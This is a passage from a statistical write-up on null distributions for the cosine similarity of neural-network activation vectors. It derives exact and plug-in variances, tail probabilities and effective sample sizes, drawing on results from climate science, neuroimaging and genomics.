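Smith and colleagues also minimise the variance over the eigenvalues, holding the ratio of mean to standard deviation fixed on every axis. At the minimum, the eigenvalues are nearly equal, with none more than twice another, and the smaller ones are on the axes with large means. This result relies on the constant-length formula, so it is most reliable when the means are small. For centred data, it reduces to equal eigenvalues, and a much more general proof exists for that case.

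### An exact identity

Let u = x/|x| and v = y/|y| be the directions of two independent vectors, and let M₁ and M₂ be their direction matrices, the averages of uuᵀ and vvᵀ. The squared cosine is

(u·v)² = uᵀvvᵀu = tr(uuᵀvvᵀ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Because u and v are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[cos²] = tr(M₁M₂).

This holds for any two distributions and any d, with no approximation. When both vectors come from the same distribution, E[cos²] = tr(M²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of M. Call those eigenvalues δ₁, …, δ_d. Since they add up to 1, expanding the square in Σ(δᵢ − 1/d)² shows that

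tr(M²) = 1/d + Σ(δᵢ − 1/d)².

So the mean squared cosine is at least 1/d, and it equals 1/d only if every δᵢ is 1/d, which means M = I/d. Spreading directions equally therefore minimises the mean squared cosine, whether or not the data are Gaussian. This is a known result in frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that generalise a basis, where the average squared inner product is called the *frame potential*. *Probabilistic frames* (2011) gives the lower bound for distributions whose average squared length is 1, and *Random Tight Frames* (2011) characterises the distributions on the sphere that reach it.

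If M₁ = I/d, then tr(M₁M₂) = tr(M₂)/d = 1/d for any M₂. This agrees with the earlier result that only one of the two vectors has to be uniform.

The bound of 1/d applies only when both vectors have the same direction matrix. If text-derived and image-derived vectors lie in perpendicular subspaces, the mean squared cosine, tr(M₁M₂), is zero, however concentrated each set is. For a fixed v, the mean squared cosine is again vᵀM₁v, so the null distribution can be much wider for one direction than for another.

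The second moment equals the variance only when the mean cosine is zero. Any distribution that is symmetric about the origin guarantees that, including a centred Gaussian. Subtracting the mean from skewed data doesn't. (In one dimension, let x be 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Its mean is zero, but the average of its sign is −1/3, so two independent draws have an average cosine of 1/9.)

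### Where the plug-in variance fails

The plug-in variance would be exact if M had the covariance's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. For Gaussian data with unequal eigenvalues, M does not, and the difference is easy to see in two dimensions. With covariance eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the same ratio as for the toy activations, the plug-in variance is again (81 + 1)/100 = 0.82.

The first eigenvalue of M is the average of 9Z₁²/(9Z₁² + Z₂²). Dividing through by Z₁² turns this into 9/(9 + t²), where t = Z₂/Z₁ has the Cauchy density 1/(π(1 + t²)). Partial fractions give

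9 / ((9 + t²)(1 + t²)) = (9/8) · [1/(1 + t²) − 1/(9 + t²)].

The two terms in the brackets integrate to π and π/3, so δ₁ = (9/8)(1 − 1/3) = 3/4 and δ₂ = 1/4. The exact variance is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, and the plug-in is nearly a third too high. (*Spatial Sign Correlation* (2014) treats the two-dimensional case by complex integration.)

The cosine has a variance of 0.82 for the toy activations and 0.625 for the Gaussian data, although their covariances have the same shape. The Gaussian vectors differ in length, and the longer ones tend to lie along the first principal direction. These vectors contribute heavily to the covariance, but scaling every vector to length 1 gives them the same weight as the shorter ones, which lowers the variance of the cosine.

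Dürre, Tyler and Vogel (2015), in *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix*, solve the problem for any number of dimensions. Their spatial sign covariance matrix is M under another name. For Gaussian data with mean zero,

δᵢ = (λᵢ/2) ∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + λᵢx) · √((1 + λ₁x)(1 + λ₂x) ⋯ (1 + λ_dx))].

The derivation starts from the fact that 1/S is the integral of e^(−sS) over s from 0 to infinity, where S = ΣλⱼZⱼ² is the squared length. So δᵢ is the integral of E[λᵢZᵢ² e^(−sS)]. The coordinates are independent, so this expectation is a product. Each j other than i contributes the factor E[e^(−sλⱼZⱼ²)] = (1 + 2λⱼs)^(−1/2), and coordinate i contributes λᵢ(1 + 2λᵢs)^(−3/2). Substituting x = 2s gives the formula. Dürre and colleagues evaluated it in standard software without trouble at 10,000 dimensions.

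They also prove that the eigenvalues of M are closer together than those of the covariance: if λᵢ > λⱼ > 0, then δᵢ/δⱼ < λᵢ/λⱼ. This settles the direction of the plug-in's error. Let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ be each direction's share of the variance, in decreasing order. The ratio δᵢ/pᵢ rises as pᵢ falls, and both sets of numbers add up to 1, so there is some k with δᵢ ≤ pᵢ up to k and δᵢ ≥ pᵢ after it. Now consider

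Σpᵢ² − Σδᵢ² = Σ(pᵢ − δᵢ)(pᵢ + δᵢ).

The factor pᵢ + δᵢ is at least p_k + δ_k where pᵢ − δᵢ is positive, and at most p_k + δ_k where it is negative. So the sum is at least (p_k + δ_k) · Σ(pᵢ − δᵢ), which is zero. For centred Gaussian vectors with a common covariance, the plug-in variance is therefore never too small, and a researcher who uses it will overstate the null spread, if anything. (That guarantee doesn't extend to all data. In the earlier example with rare values of ±10, the plug-in gives 0.5 and the true figure is 0.98.)

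How far too large is it? Scale the eigenvalues to add up to 1, so that S has mean 1, and expand 1/S as 1 − (S − 1) + (S − 1)². Keeping the leading terms gives δᵢ ≈ pᵢ − 2pᵢ² + 2pᵢΣp². Squaring and adding,

tr(M²) ≈ Σp² − 4Σp³ + 4(Σp²)².

The plug-in variance is too large by about 4(Σp³/Σp² − Σp²) times its own value. This factor is less than four times the largest share p of the variance in any one direction, so if no direction has more than 1% of the variance, the error is at most about 4%. With equal eigenvalues, the two terms cancel and the plug-in variance is exact.

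### One spectrum worked in full

Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as λᵢ = 1/i in d = 1,000 dimensions. The sums are

Σλ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000 = 7.485

Σλ² = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/1000² = 1.644

PR = 7.485²/1.644 = 34.1.

The plug-in standard deviation is 1/√34.1 = 0.171, more than five times the isotropic 0.032. A PR of 34.1 is not extreme for a language model, since Oskin found values of about 10 in the middle and about 70 at the last layer of small models.

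To get the exact figure, the integral for M becomes

δᵢ = ½ ∫₀^∞ dx / [(i + x) · √((1 + x)(1 + x/2) ⋯ (1 + x/1000))].

Numerical integration gives the following values.

| Principal direction i | Share of the variance, pᵢ | Eigenvalue of M, δᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.34% | 1.36% |
| 100 | 0.134% | 0.140% |
| 1000 | 0.0134% | 0.0140% |

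Only the first few directions lose much, and the rest gain slightly. The squares of all 1,000 values of δᵢ add up to 0.0236, so the exact standard deviation is 0.154. The exact variance is 19% below the plug-in variance, whereas the first-order estimate of this gap is 27%. The plug-in standard deviation is about 11% above the exact one, which is a small error compared with the factor of five between either of them and 0.032.

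A cosine of 0.2 is 6.3 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, 1.2 by the plug-in calculation and 1.3 by the exact one. For a cosine of 0.5, the corresponding figures are 15.8, 2.9 and 3.2.

With this spectrum, the standard deviation of the cosine shrinks only slowly as dimensions are added. Σλ grows like the logarithm of d and Σλ² hardly grows at all, so at d = 4,096 PR is only 48 and the plug-in standard deviation is 0.144. At a million dimensions the standard deviation would be about 0.09, whereas the isotropic null would give 0.001.

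If one of the vectors is fixed, the standard deviation of its cosine with a random vector depends strongly on its direction. It is √δ₁ = 0.34 if the fixed vector lies along the first principal direction and √δ₁₀₀₀ = 0.012 if it lies along the last, so 1/√d can also be too large. For example, if a steering vector lies mostly in low-variance directions, a cosine of 0.05 with a random activation difference could be four standard deviations from zero, although the isotropic null would put it at 1.6.

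### The shape of the distribution

Setting a threshold requires knowing the shape of the distribution as well as its standard deviation. Huang and colleagues justify their three-sigma criterion by noting that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within it, but that figure relies on the near-normal shape of the isotropic null.

*Excess kurtosis* is a common measure of how heavy the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero. For the dot product in the numerator it follows from the characteristic function that Smith and colleagues derive. After scaling, this is the product of the factors (1 + pᵢ²t²)^(−1/2). The t⁴ term of its logarithm is ¼Σp⁴, and multiplying by 4! = 24 gives a fourth cumulant of 6Σp⁴. Hence the excess kurtosis of the dot product is

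6Σλ⁴ / (Σλ²)².

For the 1/i spectrum, the excess kurtosis of the dot product is 6 × 1.082/1.644² = 2.4. If the cosine had tails this heavy, values beyond three standard deviations would be several times more common than under a normal distribution.

But it doesn't have such tails. The same independence argument as for the second moment gives

E[cos⁴] = Σᵢ E[uᵢ⁴]² + 3 Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[uᵢ²uⱼ²]²,

and Dürre and colleagues provide one-dimensional integrals for both kinds of average. For this spectrum E[cos⁴] comes to about 0.00175, and dividing by 0.0236² gives a kurtosis of 3.1, an excess of only about 0.1. Very large dot products mostly come from vectors that are unusually long in the leading directions, and dividing by the lengths takes that away. Here the constant-length approximation gets the spread nearly right and the tails quite wrong.

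The normal table is reasonably accurate for the 1/i spectrum. A threshold of three plug-in standard deviations is a cosine of 0.51, which equals 3.3 exact standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one unrelated pair in a thousand would pass it.

Heavy tails do appear when one direction stands out from a flat background. Suppose one direction has 10% of the variance and 9,999 others share the rest equally. The flat part keeps the vectors' lengths fairly constant, so dividing by them does little to reduce the dot product's heavy tails. The cosine is close to u₁v₁, a product of two independent variables that is usually small but occasionally large. The cosine's standard deviation is 0.087 and its excess kurtosis is 2.4. By numerical integration, about 1.5% of unrelated pairs fall beyond three standard deviations, more than five times the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution.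 Using the plug-in standard deviation of 0.100 lowers this to 0.65%, still more than twice the normal rate.

If one direction has 99% of the variance, almost every vector points nearly along it, one way or the other, so the cosine is usually close to 1 or −1. About two thirds of unrelated pairs have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9. The standard deviation is 0.88, so a threshold of three standard deviations would be 2.65, which no cosine can reach. The same threshold is out of reach for any null with a standard deviation above 1/3. By the plug-in formula, this includes any PR below 9, and several of the models measured so far are in that range.

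| Gaussian data | Plug-in SD | Exact SD | Excess kurtosis, dot product | Excess kurtosis, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal eigenvalues, d = 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| λᵢ = 1/i, d = 1,000 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| One direction with 10%, rest equal, d = 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| One direction with 99%, rest equal, d = 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 6.0 | −1.9 |

PR alone doesn't determine the shape of the cosine's null distribution. The spectrum with 10% of the variance in one direction has a PR of 99, nearly three times that of the 1/i spectrum, yet it produces a distribution with much heavier tails relative to its spread.

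### Exact tail probabilities

For Gaussian data there is no need to rely on a normal curve at all. Fix the direction v of one vector and take a threshold c between 0 and 1. The cosine of x with v is beyond ±c exactly when (x·v)² > c²|x|², which rearranges to

xᵀ(vvᵀ − c²I)x > 0.

The left side is a quadratic function of a normal vector, and in suitable coordinates it is a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, w₁Z₁² + … + w_dZ_d². The weights are the eigenvalues of Σ^(1/2)(vvᵀ − c²I)Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. One weight is positive and the others are negative, or zero if Σ has zero eigenvalues. We need the probability that the sum is positive.

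If v is the first principal direction, the first weight is (1 − c²)λ₁ and the others are −c²λᵢ. With the 1/i spectrum and c = 0.5, the condition is 0.75Z₁² > 0.25(Z₂²/2 + Z₃²/3 + … + Z₁₀₀₀²/1000). About 15% of random vectors satisfy it.

No closed formula exists for general weights, but Imhof's method reduces the calculation to a single integral by inverting the characteristic function:

P(sum > 0) = ½ + (1/π) ∫₀^∞ sin θ(s) / (s · ρ(s)) ds,

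where θ(s) = ½ Σ arctan(wᵢs) and ρ(s) is the product of the factors (1 + wᵢ²s²)^(1/4). Half of this probability is the chance of a cosine above c, and half is the chance of one below −c. When both vectors are random, calculate the probability for many random draws of v and average the results.

Davies extended the method to sums that also contain a normal term. The cosine doesn't need this extension, but his 1980 algorithm is a common implementation of the method. *An efficient and accurate approximation to the distribution of quadratic forms* (2020) uses it as the exact benchmark for a faster approximation. Several of the fast approximations don't work for cosines. Those of Liu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues require all the weights to have the same sign, as Das (2024) points out in *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution*.

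Das provides open-source code for Imhof's method in Matlab and Python. The existing exact methods work well in the centre of the distribution but lose accuracy or speed in the far tails, so the Matlab toolbox includes a slower version with higher numerical precision.

One of Das's new methods can compute probabilities as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸ by sending rays out from the centre of the normal distribution and integrating along each ray. This won't help with a cosine, because a vector's cosine with v depends only on the vector's direction, so each ray is wholly inside or wholly outside the region where the cosine exceeds c. In more than four dimensions, where the method chooses rays at random, it amounts to simulating vectors and counting how many fall in that region.

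Counting simulated pairs is accurate enough to set a threshold that 1% or 0.1% of unrelated pairs should pass. For a probability such as one in a billion, a million simulated pairs would probably contain no cases, so the integral is worth the extra work. The integral is exact only for Gaussian vectors with the covariance supplied, and a probability that small is very sensitive to both assumptions.

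## What the theory of correlation between dependent data adds

Climate scientists, neuroscientists and geneticists faced much the same problem long before anyone compared model activations. They use Pearson's correlation, whose textbook test assumes independent observations, but their observations are rarely independent. Their corrections all lead to the plug-in variance, which some of these researchers have checked against real data.

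### Pearson's correlation and its textbook null

Pearson's correlation r is the cosine of two vectors after subtracting from each the average of its own coordinates. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 10/14 ≈ 0.71. Both averages are 2, so subtracting them leaves (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and r = −1.

Pearson's correlation subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates from each of them, and this mean can differ between vectors. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1) but leaves the rest of any offset the vectors share. Subtracting the mean activation over a dataset is a different operation, because it subtracts the same vector for every text, and that vector's entries can differ from each other.

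Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, make this distinction for weather maps. When they correlate two maps, they subtract the long-run average at each location but not each map's own average over locations. Their "correlation" is therefore the cosine of centred data.

The textbook null distribution, which Student worked out in 1908, is for n independent pairs of observations, such as the heights and incomes of n people. If height and income are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation r has mean 0 and variance 1/(n − 1). Fisher's version uses arctanh(r), which is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3).

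Applying this test to two activations treats the d coordinates as the n people. But the coordinates are not independent draws from one population, because some have far larger variances than others and many are correlated, including thousands in OLMo-3.

### Shuffling coordinates

A permutation test, which seems to avoid these assumptions, shuffles the coordinates of one vector many times, recalculates r each time, and uses the spread of the results as the null. But we can calculate that spread in advance for any pair of vectors.

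1. Centre both vectors and scale them to length 1. Call the results a and b, so Σaᵢ = Σbᵢ = 0, Σaᵢ² = Σbᵢ² = 1 and r = Σaᵢbᵢ.
2. Shuffling a puts each of its entries in each position equally often. The average entry is 0, so r has mean 0, and the average squared entry is 1/d.
3. Since 0 = (Σaᵢ)² = 1 + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢaⱼ, the product of the entries in two different positions averages −1/(d(d − 1)). By the same argument, Σᵢ≠ⱼ bᵢbⱼ = −1.
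4. The average of r² is therefore 1/d + 1/(d(d − 1)) = 1/(d − 1).

So shuffling gives the textbook variance whatever the covariance of the activations. For the plain cosine, without the centring in step 1, the shuffled values have a variance of at most 1/(d − 1) around a fixed mean. With the 1/i spectrum in 1,000 dimensions, the true standard deviation of the cosine is 0.154, but a coordinate shuffle would estimate it as 0.032 or less.

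The test is valid only if the coordinates are *exchangeable*, meaning that under the null every reordering of them is equally probable. A massive activation can violate this condition. Suppose d = 1,000, one coordinate is always 100 or −100, and the others are 1 or −1, with every sign set by an independent coin toss. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 0.91 or −0.91, because the large coordinate contributes 10,000 of each vector's squared length of 10,999. Shuffling moves the large entry to a different position 999 times in 1,000, and the cosine then can't exceed 0.11 in magnitude, so every unrelated pair would be significant at p = 0.001.

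Exchangeability is also a problem when researchers shuffle labels between samples. Allen and Tibshirani (2018), in *Inference with Transposable Data*, consider 50 tissue samples in two groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring samples. They calculate that a z statistic that should have variance 1 has variance 9.2. Permuting the group labels is no remedy, they note, because the correlation between samples makes some permutations more probable than others. (The same concern applies to activations from prompts that share text.)

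### Effective sample size

In 1935 Bartlett kept the textbook test but replaced n with a smaller *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give r the same variance. He considered first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus independent noise. If the multiple is a in one series and b in the other, values k steps apart have correlation aᵏ in the first and bᵏ in the second.

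Scale both series to variance 1. When they are unrelated, the variance of r is approximately the sum over all pairs of time points of the product of the two correlations, divided by n². Away from the ends of the series, each time point contributes

1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …) = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab),

so the variance is (1 + ab)/(n(1 − ab)), and the effective sample size is

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

For 1,000 points with a = b = 0.8, ab is 0.64 and the effective sample size is 1000 × 0.36/1.64 ≈ 220. The standard deviation of r is then 0.067, compared with 0.032 from the textbook formula. A test meant to reject 5% of unrelated pairs would reject about 36% of them.

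If one series has no autocorrelation, ab = 0 and the effective size is the full 1,000, however strongly autocorrelated the other series is. This matches the earlier result that only one of two directions needs to be uniform. If a = 0.8 and b = −0.8, the effective size is about 4,560, more than the number of points. One series drifts slowly and the other alternates, so they vary mostly in different directions of the 1,000-dimensional space, and their correlation tends to be closer to zero than it would be for independent data.

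An effective sample size applies only to the statistic it was derived for. Bretherton and colleagues give the effective size for the mean of one such series as n(1 − a)/(1 + a). For the same 1,000 points, this is 111, about half the effective size for correlations.

Later statisticians extended the correction to any pattern of autocorrelation. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols trace this history in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (2019) and write the result in matrix form. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the n × n correlation matrices of two unrelated series, then Var(r) = tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/n².

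Afyouni and colleagues also measured how autocorrelation affects false positives in brain imaging. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's resting brain with that of 114 regions in another person's. The two recordings are unrelated, so about six regions should pass a 5% test by chance. Without a correction 40 passed, and with their own correction three did. In their simulations, the uncorrected false positive rate approached 50% when both series were strongly autocorrelated, but stayed near 5% when either series had no autocorrelation.

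Spatial data have the same problem, since neighbouring places tend to have similar values. Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989), in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*, estimate an effective sample size from the spatial structure of two maps and use it to modify the test. Dutilleul (1993), in *Modifying the t-test for assessing the correlation between 2 spatial processes*, refined their method, and his version is still in use. ESSE, a software package for brain maps, fits a curve to how similarity falls with distance, uses the curve to estimate both covariance matrices, and then applies Dutilleul's formula.

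Without such a correction, the number of observations in a map is somewhat arbitrary. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* (2024) makes this point about brain maps, which can be divided into thousands of points or a few regions, giving very different p-values for the same correlation. The effective size is much more stable. In Bretherton and colleagues' main example, which uses maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, 672 grid points are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and that number hardly changed when they coarsened the grid to a spacing of 1,500 km. With about 20 effective dimensions, two maps need a correlation above 0.37 to pass a one-sided 5% test, compared with 0.064 for 672 independent points.

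The number of coordinates in an activation is arbitrary in the same way. If a wider model's activations still varied along the same few directions, d would be larger but the null distribution would not be narrower.

### Efron's microarrays

The closest parallel to comparing activations comes from genetics. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, so its output, like an activation, is a long vector of correlated numbers in no meaningful order. Standard methods assume that the arrays in a study are independent. *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?* (Efron, 2009) tests this assumption on data from a heart disease study with 20,426 genes and 63 arrays, one for each of 44 healthy people and 19 patients.

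After he had standardised the rows and columns of the healthy subjects' data, arrays 31 and 32 had a correlation of 0.805. If the genes were independent observations, this would be 115 standard deviations from zero. But genes rise and fall together. Let m be the number of genes and α the root-mean-square correlation between pairs of them. For normal data, Efron's second theorem gives the effective sample size as

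m / (1 + (m − 1)α²).

His estimate of α is 0.241, so the denominator is 1 + 20,425 × 0.0581 ≈ 1,187, and the 20,426 genes count as 17.2 independent genes. The null standard deviation is 1/√17.2 = 0.241, and 0.805 is 3.3 standard deviations from zero.

Efron also had to allow for multiple comparisons, because the 44 healthy subjects' arrays form 946 pairs. Using the null for 17.2 independent pairs of observations and a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, he found seven significant correlations, including the correlation of 0.805. All seven were at least 0.723 and were among arrays 27 to 32. The shape of the null matters when the effective sample size is this small. When Efron instead used a normal curve with the same standard deviation, the cut-off rose to 0.780 and two of the seven correlations were no longer significant.

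In a separate test, Efron took the leading pattern of variation across the 44 arrays and measured whether its high values came in blocks when the arrays were in the order the laboratory had processed them. Only three of 5,000 random reorderings gave a blockier pattern (p = 0.0006). This permutation test is valid because every ordering of the arrays is equally likely if they are independent draws from one distribution, but this does not hold for the genes.

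Efron's first theorem identifies a circularity that also affects activations. When the data matrix has row and column means of zero, the entries of the covariance matrix between arrays have the same average square as those of the covariance matrix between genes, whether or not the arrays are independent. The version for cosines takes one line. If the unit vectors u₁, …, u_n have direction matrix M, then

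(1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ (uⱼ·uₖ)² = tr(M²).

The right side is the null's mean squared cosine, calculated from the vectors' own direction matrix. The left side is the observed mean squared cosine, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. The two are always equal, so a null built from a set of vectors can't show that the set's cosines are larger than chance as a whole. It can only pick out unusual pairs, which is how Efron used it. For example, a null based on the covariance of the cybersecurity model's 171 emotion vectors could test whether optimistic and upset are unusually opposed, but not whether the emotion vectors as a whole are more closely related than expected by chance.

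Muralidharan (2010), in *Detecting column dependence when rows are correlated*, argues that one cannot, in general, get around this by estimating α while allowing for dependence between the arrays. The paper offers an estimate of α that tends to be too high, which makes the effective size too small and the test cautious.

### One formula

All of these corrections follow from the argument for the plug-in variance. If the two vectors have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₂, the same steps give

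Var(cos) ≈ tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂),

and the effective sample size is one divided by this. When both covariances are Σ, it is tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), the participation ratio (PR).

For the textbook test, subtracting each vector's mean turns the identity matrix into P, the identity minus the matrix whose entries are all 1/n. P has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0, so its PR is n − 1.

For Efron's test, the matrix is the correlation matrix R between genes. Its trace is m, because every gene has a correlation of 1 with itself. The trace of R² is the sum of all the squared entries, which is m from the diagonal and m(m − 1)α² from the rest. So

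PR = m² / (m + m(m − 1)α²) = m / (1 + (m − 1)α²),

which is exactly Efron's effective size.

| Setting | Σ₁ and Σ₂ | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook test | P for both | n − 1 |
| Autoregressive series | correlations aᵏ and bᵏ at lag k | n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) |
| Two maps | correlations that fall with distance | n² / tr(Σ₁Σ₂) |
| Two microarrays | R for both | m/(1 + (m − 1)α²) |
| Two activations | Σ for both | PR |

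Efron's formula shows that weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective size. In a model with m = 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, a root-mean-square correlation α of 0.1 between coordinates reduces the effective size to 98, and an α of 0.05 reduces it to 364. For large m the effective size is close to 1/α², so adding coordinates with the same typical correlation barely increases it. The formula requires coordinates scaled to equal variance, so the effective size of raw activations has to be computed as the participation ratio (PR) of their covariance matrix.

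The two-matrix form is useful when the vectors come from different sources, such as text and images or two layers of a model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tr(Σ₁Σ₂) is at most √(tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²)), so the effective size is at least √(PR₁ · PR₂). If the participation ratios are 10 and 70, as in the middle and last layers of Oskin's small models, the effective size is at least 26 and the plug-in standard deviation is at most 0.19.

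### Which parts carry over to activations

The variance formula also applies to activations, because its derivation uses only the covariance matrices, whether the coordinates are times, places or neurons. But the constant-length step is safer for time series than for activations. In the autoregressive example with a = 0.8, every eigenvalue of the 1,000 × 1,000 correlation matrix lies between 1/9 and 9, so no direction has more than 0.9% of the variance. By the earlier bound, the plug-in variance is then too high by less than about 4% for Gaussian data. In activations, the leading direction can have 10% of the variance, or even more than half.

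Bretherton and colleagues propose a complete test that treats the correlation of two maps as if it came from independent data with PR dimensions, which gives a t distribution with PR − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution closely matched the correlations between pairs of real pressure maps. The fit was nearly perfect for simulated normal data with ten fairly even variances, but the test was too cautious for simulated data in which one of 11 directions had half of the variance. It did not overstate the significance of a correlation in any of their examples.

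The t distribution is not accurate for every spectrum. In the earlier heavy-tailed case, where one direction out of 10,000 has 10% of the variance, it predicts that about 0.24% of unrelated pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.3, but the actual figure is about 0.65%.

The other fields can also use the order of data points or the distance between them, but activation coordinates have neither. If the statistical properties of a time series don't change over time, the correlation between two points depends only on the gap between them. The autoregressive model reduces the whole matrix to one number, which a researcher can estimate from a single series. On a map, distance has the same role as the gap in time. Coordinate 5 of an activation is no closer to coordinate 6 than to coordinate 4,000, so nothing comparable reduces the 8.4 million separate entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix to a few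 parameters.

Dependence is difficult to estimate even when the data have an order. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, point out that summing estimated autocorrelations over many lags accumulates noise, so they assume a bell-shaped autocorrelation. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (2024) notes that the estimated variance of r can even be negative, in which case the usual practice is to use 1/n instead.

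Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can run a model on as many texts as they like and estimate Σ from the activations. They don't have to estimate every entry accurately, because PR needs only two traces. Bretherton and colleagues find that an estimate of PR from T independent normal samples is too low by a factor of about 1 + PR/T. With 200 activations, a true PR of 200 would be estimated at about 100, giving a null standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.07. For the OLMo-3 activations from 240 texts, the correction only raises the estimated PR from 14.7 to about 15.7.

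Brain researchers also disagree about what counts as random, and the disagreement applies to steering vectors too. Many compare a real map with surrogate maps that have the same spatial autocorrelation. But *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* (2026) argues that a map averaged over many people approaches a fixed quantity, and the remaining randomness comes from which people took part. A steering vector averaged over enough texts also approaches a fixed direction. Resampling the texts shows how precisely a researcher has measured its cosine with another vector. Estimating how often an unrelated direction would match the steering vector equally well requires defining which directions count as unrelated, however many texts are used.

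## What happens when activations are not Gaussian

The exact results for the cosine (the eigenvalues of M, the kurtosis and the tail probabilities) assume Gaussian vectors, but activations are not Gaussian. The results still hold if the only departure from Gaussian is heavy tails. They can fail when long activations point in different directions from short ones.

### Elliptical distributions

A random vector x has a centred *elliptical distribution* if it can be written as x = RAU, where U is uniform on the unit sphere, A is a fixed matrix, and R is a positive random number independent of U. A sets the shape of the distribution's ellipsoidal contours, and R scales the vector's length. The Gaussian with covariance Σ = AAᵀ is one example. The multivariate t and Cauchy distributions are also elliptical, but extreme values are much more common in them than in the Gaussian.

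All centred elliptical distributions with the same A have the same null distribution for the cosine. The proof takes three lines:

1. x/|x| = RAU/(R|AU|) = AU/|AU|, so R cancels.
2. A Gaussian vector with covariance AAᵀ has the same A and U and only a different R, so its direction has the same distribution.
3. The cosine of two independent vectors depends only on their directions, so its distribution is the same too.

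Anderson and Fang (1990), in *Theory and Applications of Elliptically Contoured and Related Distributions*, state that for spherical distributions, where A is the identity, any statistic unchanged by rescaling the vector has the same distribution as it would for normal data.

The distribution of AU/|AU| on the sphere is called the *angular central Gaussian*. David Tyler used it in 1987 to construct a robust estimator of covariance. Its density comes from adding up the Gaussian density along the ray in direction u:

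∫₀^∞ r^(d−1) exp(−r² uᵀΣ⁻¹u / 2) dr, which is proportional to (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)^(−d/2).

Kent (2023), in *Directional Distributions and the Half-Angle Principle*, gives the density's normalizing constant as 1/√det Σ divided by the surface area of the sphere. Rescaling Σ doesn't change the density, so only the ratios of the eigenvalues matter. The density is also the same at u and −u, which makes the mean cosine zero.

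The integral for the eigenvalues of M and Imhof's method therefore apply to every centred elliptical distribution, even if the two vectors have different distributions of R. The multivariate Cauchy distribution, for example, has infinite variances, so there is no covariance matrix from which to compute the plug-in variance. But M still exists, and the null distribution is the same as for a Gaussian with the same A.

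Heavy tails make Σ harder to estimate. *Elliptical symmetry*, a survey by the statistician Davy Paindaveine, gives the large-sample variance of the estimated shape as (1 + κ) times its Gaussian value, where κ is one third of the excess kurtosis of a single coordinate. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom has κ = 2, so it requires three times as many activations as Gaussian data would for the same precision. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the fourth moment is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

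Heavy tails also lower the estimated participation ratio (PR). For T Gaussian samples, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 1 + PR/T. This error comes from the average fourth power of the activation vectors' length, which heavy tails increase, so the factor becomes about 1 + (1 + κ)PR/T. With 200 activations, a true PR of 200 and κ = 1, the estimate would be about 67, compared with 100 for Gaussian data. Tyler's estimator avoids this problem because it uses only the directions of the centred vectors.

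### When length depends on direction

Write r for the length of a centred activation and u for its direction. Then

Σ = E[r²uuᵀ] and M = E[uuᵀ].

The covariance weights each activation's direction by the activation's squared length, whereas M weights all directions equally. If the length r is independent of the direction u, the two matrices are proportional and the plug-in variance is exact. For elliptical data with unequal eigenvalues, the plug-in variance is only slightly off, as in the Gaussian case.

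Massive activations are far from Gaussian. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise. One or two early blocks of the network strongly amplify inputs that align with a particular direction, and add huge values to a few coordinates of a few tokens' activation vectors. These coordinates spike together in nearly fixed ratios, so the affected vectors are very long and nearly parallel. Later blocks usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so these vectors stay almost unchanged until blocks near the end cancel the spike.

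Clusters cause a different problem. Suppose activations fall into 20 equally common topics, and the cosine is 0.5 within a topic and −0.026 between topics, so that the average is zero. The standard deviation is 0.115. One pair in 20 shares a topic, and its cosine is more than four standard deviations from zero, where a normal distribution would put fewer than one pair in 70,000. Here the standard deviation is right and the normal table is useless. (Whether two activations on the same topic count as "unrelated" is something the null hypothesis has to state.)

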